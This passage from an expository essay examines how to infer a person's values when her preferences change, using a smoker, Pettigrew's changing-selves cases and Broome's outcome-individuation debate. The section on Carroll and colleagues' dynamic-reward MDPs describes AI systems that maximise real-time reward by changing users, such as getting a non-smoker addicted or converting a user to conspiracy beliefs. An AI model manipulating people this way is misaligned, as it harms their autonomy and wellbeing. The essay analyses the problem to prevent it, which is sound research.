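In a harmful addiction such as heroin, by contrast, each use reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. Suppose a dose gives 10 units of euphoria at first and the user wants 20, so he takes two doses. When a dose gives only 5 units, each unit takes twice as much heroin and so costs twice as much. He settles for 16 units, which takes 3.2 doses. He now uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his taste for euphoria hasn't changed. His heroin use rises only if he doesn't cut back much on euphoria when it gets more expensive.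 Stigler and Becker therefore argue that insensitivity to price causes the growing use, whereas the usual explanation is that growing use causes the insensitivity.

They also conclude that someone who accurately foresees the harm and uses heroin anyway is better off than if someone had prevented him. By the same reasoning, the assistant should leave the cigarettes alone. But the conclusion depends on accurate foresight and a stable taste. This smoker rates tonight's cigarette differently at nine in the morning than at nine in the evening, so at least one of those conditions fails.

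One possible reason is that in the morning she underestimates how strong her craving will be. Another is the extra weight on the present in Gruber and Köszegi's second model of smoking. Suppose the cigarette gives her 6 units of pleasure and causes 10 units of later harm. In the morning she counts both in full and gets −4. If in the evening she counts only 30% of the harm, she gets +3. She cares about pleasure and health at both times, but by her own full count she would be better off without the cigarette. (Stigler and Becker think that consistently stable tastes leave no room for favouring the present over the future, so they wouldn't accept this explanation.)

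### The case for changing values

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, agrees that some apparent changes of taste are not real changes. He imagines preferring lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend asks him on Monday which to deliver on Friday, he should say chocolate, because he always values the pleasure of eating ice cream and only the flavour that provides it changes.

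In this example, he gives the same answer on Monday and on Friday about what he should eat on Friday. This suggests that an observer could usefully check whether a person's answers about the same dated event stay the same over time. A worker who has just had coffee doesn't want another now, but she will probably agree that she'll want one tomorrow morning. A fixed reward that depends on how recently she had coffee describes her well. The smoker's answer about the same cigarette changes over time. A false belief or a bias towards the present could explain the change, but if the observer can rule those out, a change in what she values becomes much more plausible.

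Pettigrew thinks such changes do happen. In his example, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity only a little more than self-direction, and conservation work would suit her as she is. Police work would frustrate her at first, but the training would probably make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would now.

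Someone who believes in unchanging values can say that Aneri only ever values being in situations that she endorses at the time. On this view, she compares the careers by adding up how well each moment suits the person she will be then, and she chooses the police. Pettigrew objects that this gives too little weight to the values she has now. She would have to accept any change in her values, however drastic, as long as it made her easier to satisfy.

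He also objects that it overvalues getting what one wants in the moment. Another character, Chinara, is thinking of writing a novel. While she works on it, she will badly want to have written one, but she expects to stop caring once she has finished. She will never have what she wants while she wants it. It would still be odd to call her irrational for writing the novel.

Pettigrew's own solution, according to a project description from the University of Bristol, is to use a weighted average of a person's values at different times. In a blog post, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. Suppose Aneri would rate conservation work at 6 both now and later, but police work at 2 now and 7 later. In a simple version of the average, she should join the police only if her present values get less than a fifth of the weight. Most of the remaining difficulty is in choosing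 the weights, and Pettigrew devotes much of his book to it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Stigler and Becker want to explain and predict behaviour, and a fixed reward that depends on Aneri's training might predict her career well. Pettigrew wants to know which of her values she should use when she chooses. Predicting her career doesn't answer that question, because her choice of career also determines which values she will later have.

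### How finely may we describe an outcome?

The fixed-reward account of the smoker treats smoking with a craving and smoking without one as different outcomes. Philosophers have argued about when such distinctions are legitimate. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) reconstructs an argument from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) about a man named Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences are circular, which is a standard sign of irrationality.

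Maurice can defend his preferences on the grounds that staying at home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have visited Rome. If those are two different outcomes, his preferences form an ordinary ranking: home instead of Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home instead of mountaineering.

Broome worries that this defence always works. Anyone with circular preferences can keep splitting outcomes in two until the circle disappears, so the rule against circular preferences rules out nothing. An observer who adds variables to the state until one reward fits has the same problem.

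He proposes that two outcomes count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference gives them no reason to care. If fear of looking like a coward is a good reason to prefer one kind of staying at home to the other, Maurice can treat them as different outcomes. Otherwise, they are one outcome and his preferences are circular.

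Craving passes the earlier test for an added variable because an experimenter can change it independently, for instance with a nicotine patch. Broome's test depends on whether the craving gives her a good reason to smoke, and a blood test could show only that the craving is real. The craving probably gives her some reason, because a cigarette that relieves discomfort benefits her in a way that another cigarette doesn't. The time of her judgement looks like a worse candidate. Whether she rates tonight's cigarette at breakfast or tonight, it is the same cigarette smoked with the same craving, so her two ratings really conflict.

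Many economists and philosophers will dislike Broome's limit because it requires a view about which preferences are reasonable. They would rather say that any consistent preferences are rational. Broome replies that, without some such limit, requiring consistency does not constrain the choices people actually face.

James Dreier proposes a milder test, asking whether Maurice himself cares about the difference. Would he prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering? Nobody could face that choice, but his answer might show what matters to him. Mamou points out that this question can miss a person's reason. A woman with the same circular preferences might get homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reason has nothing to do with mountaineering.

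Mamou thinks standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything the person cares about, so the theory can't be used to check whether it does. IRL makes the same assumption about the state.

### When the assistant can change the person

So far the smoker's cravings have come and gone by themselves. The choice of representation matters more when an AI system can affect those cravings. Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which adds a set of cognitive states, θ, to an ordinary MDP, each with its own reward function R_θ. The AI system chooses the actions, and the transition probabilities P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) describe how those actions change both the world and the person.

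If craving is part of the state, a fixed reward function gives smoking while craving a single value. A DR-MDP gives it two, the −4 the smoker assigns it in the morning and the +3 she assigns it in the evening. It therefore includes how she judges, when in one condition, what happens to her in another. Her problem is what Carroll and colleagues call "normatively ambiguous", because no policy is best according to every reward function she could come to have.

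According to Carroll and colleagues, treating θ as an ordinary part of the state can mean either of two things. It may leave open which θ to use in evaluating each event, in which case the ambiguity remains. Or it may mean evaluating each moment by the person's condition at that moment, which is the real-time reward from the earlier example about conspiracy theories and can reward a system for changing the person.

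The same thing happens with cigarettes. Suppose someone who has never smoked rates her first cigarette at −4, but it leaves her with a craving, so she rates each later one at +3. Three cigarettes are worth 2 in total, compared with 0 for never smoking, so an assistant that maximises real-time reward over three or more offers would get her addicted.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two reward functions, predictable transitions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

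The person's behaviour may not reveal whether getting her addicted would benefit her, just as the office worker's choices couldn't show whether she was happier in coffee mode or desk mode. Smoking and not smoking during a craving could be worth +3 and 0, or −1 and −4 if the craving makes her miserable either way. If the second pair is right, the assistant would have no reason to get her addicted. Her decision whether to start smoking could help to show which pair is right, but only if she planned for her cravings.

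Making the assistant short-sighted isn't a general solution. An assistant that looks only two cigarettes ahead would leave the non-smoker alone, because −4 + 3 is less than 0. But Carroll and colleagues also describe a recommender system that causes harm when it is short-sighted, because it can offer clickbait, which increases a user's reward now but damages her trust later.

### Eight rules for combining rewards

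Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what an AI system should maximise when a person's rewards can change. Three of their examples show how the rules differ:

- Bob is the man from the conspiracy-theory example, who starts out disliking what he would later want to see.
- Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and the system could motivate him to become one. Once he was a poet, he would hate it.
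- Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she had exercised, she would want it to nudge her even at times when she was tired.

The table shows what the best policy under each rule does if Bob starts as a non-believer, Derek as an ambitious non-poet and Diana as tired.

| Rule | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person judges each moment as she is at that moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
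| The person as she ends up judges everything | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Nudges her |
| The person as she started judges everything | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| The person as she would have been without the system judges each moment | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| The first rule, but the system may not affect how her rewards develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
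| The system considers only the next step, judged as the person is now | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| One of her reward functions counts as correct | Depends which one | Depends which one | Depends which one |
| The system acts only if all her reward functions rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

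These rules resemble methods already in use. Carroll and colleagues compare the first to recommender systems that maximise clicks, and the second to training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers.

Many people would want the system to leave Bob and Derek alone but get Diana off the couch. None of the rules does this on its own. The columns for Bob and Diana must match in every row because their problems have the same mathematical structure. We could treat Bob and Diana differently by deciding that the unconverted Bob and the energetic Diana are the better judges, but that decision would have to come from outside the model.

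This is stronger evidence than the failure of eight particular rules, since somebody might think of a ninth. A ninth rule that used only the same states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities would also have to treat Bob and Diana alike. A more detailed model could separate them, for instance by recording that the system misled Bob. Someone would still have to decide that being misled counts against his new opinion. (The examples are very small and their numbers are invented, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would.)

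A defender of the first rule might say that if Bob's ratings are accurate, converting him benefits him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires adding ratings from different times and comparing their sizes, and philosophers dispute whether either is legitimate. Letting the unconverted Bob strengthen his objection until it outweighed the later benefits would not help, because the converted Bob could strengthen his approval in response, and so on without end.

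The last rule in the table, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is meant to avoid harm by any of the person's standards. If several policies pass, the system may not choose one when another would be better by some of the person's standards and no worse by the rest. In the smoker's case, the rule requires the assistant to leave the cigarettes, because removing them is worse than doing nothing by her evening standard. But if the assistant does her shopping and she has no cigarettes, the rule forbids buying any, because that is worse than doing nothing by her morning standard. So even the most cautious rule depends on what counts as doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues agree can be hard to define.

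### What to report about a person's values

Saying only that "she values cigarettes" leaves out most of what a reader needs to check or use the claim. A report of inferred values should first list the variables the observer assumed, both recorded and inferred, and the assumptions about noise, discounting and foresight. It should also say which outcomes the model treats as the same, because a model can match behaviour while merging outcomes that matter very differently to the person, as the reward machine did when it put a success and a trap in one node.

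Next, it should name the alternatives that the observer compared, and say which ones fitted about equally well and whether those lead to different advice. If they do, the point at which the advice changes is more useful to report than one average. For the smoker, that point is a weight of 43% on the morning rating, provided the two ratings are on the same scale.

The report should also say whether the person endorses the account, and when the observer asked her. Pettigrew describes a man named Giang who values seriousness but wishes he valued it a little less. A smoker may likewise wish she didn't want cigarettes. Pettigrew warns that such wishes often change along with the preferences they concern, so the observer should ask her both in the morning and during a craving. If she wishes the craving away even while she has it, the observer has a good reason to give the evening rating less weight.

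Approval after the fact is much weaker evidence. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid this risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has, prefer that child to any other, and be glad she didn't wait. But this hardly seems a good reason not to wait. Pettigrew takes up the same problem in a paper on nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forcing them. A person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values. An observer should therefore ask for endorsement before anyone intervenes.

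Even if the smoker endorses the account, that doesn't mean she permits anyone to act on it. She might agree that her morning rating matters more and still not want an assistant to take her cigarettes without asking. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have discussed at length how changing preferences affect rational choice, but have hardly considered how they affect autonomy.

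A short report on her might read: "Over 60 days, she rated the evening cigarette at about −4 in the morning and +3 while she craved it. The model included the time of day and her reported craving, and assumed her ratings were on the same scale at both times. A pair of switching rewards predicted her evening behavior as well as a fixed reward that depends on craving. Removing the cigarettes is the better choice if her morning rating gets more than 43% of the weight. At both times she said she would rather not want cigarettes, and in the morning she asked the assistant to lock them away."
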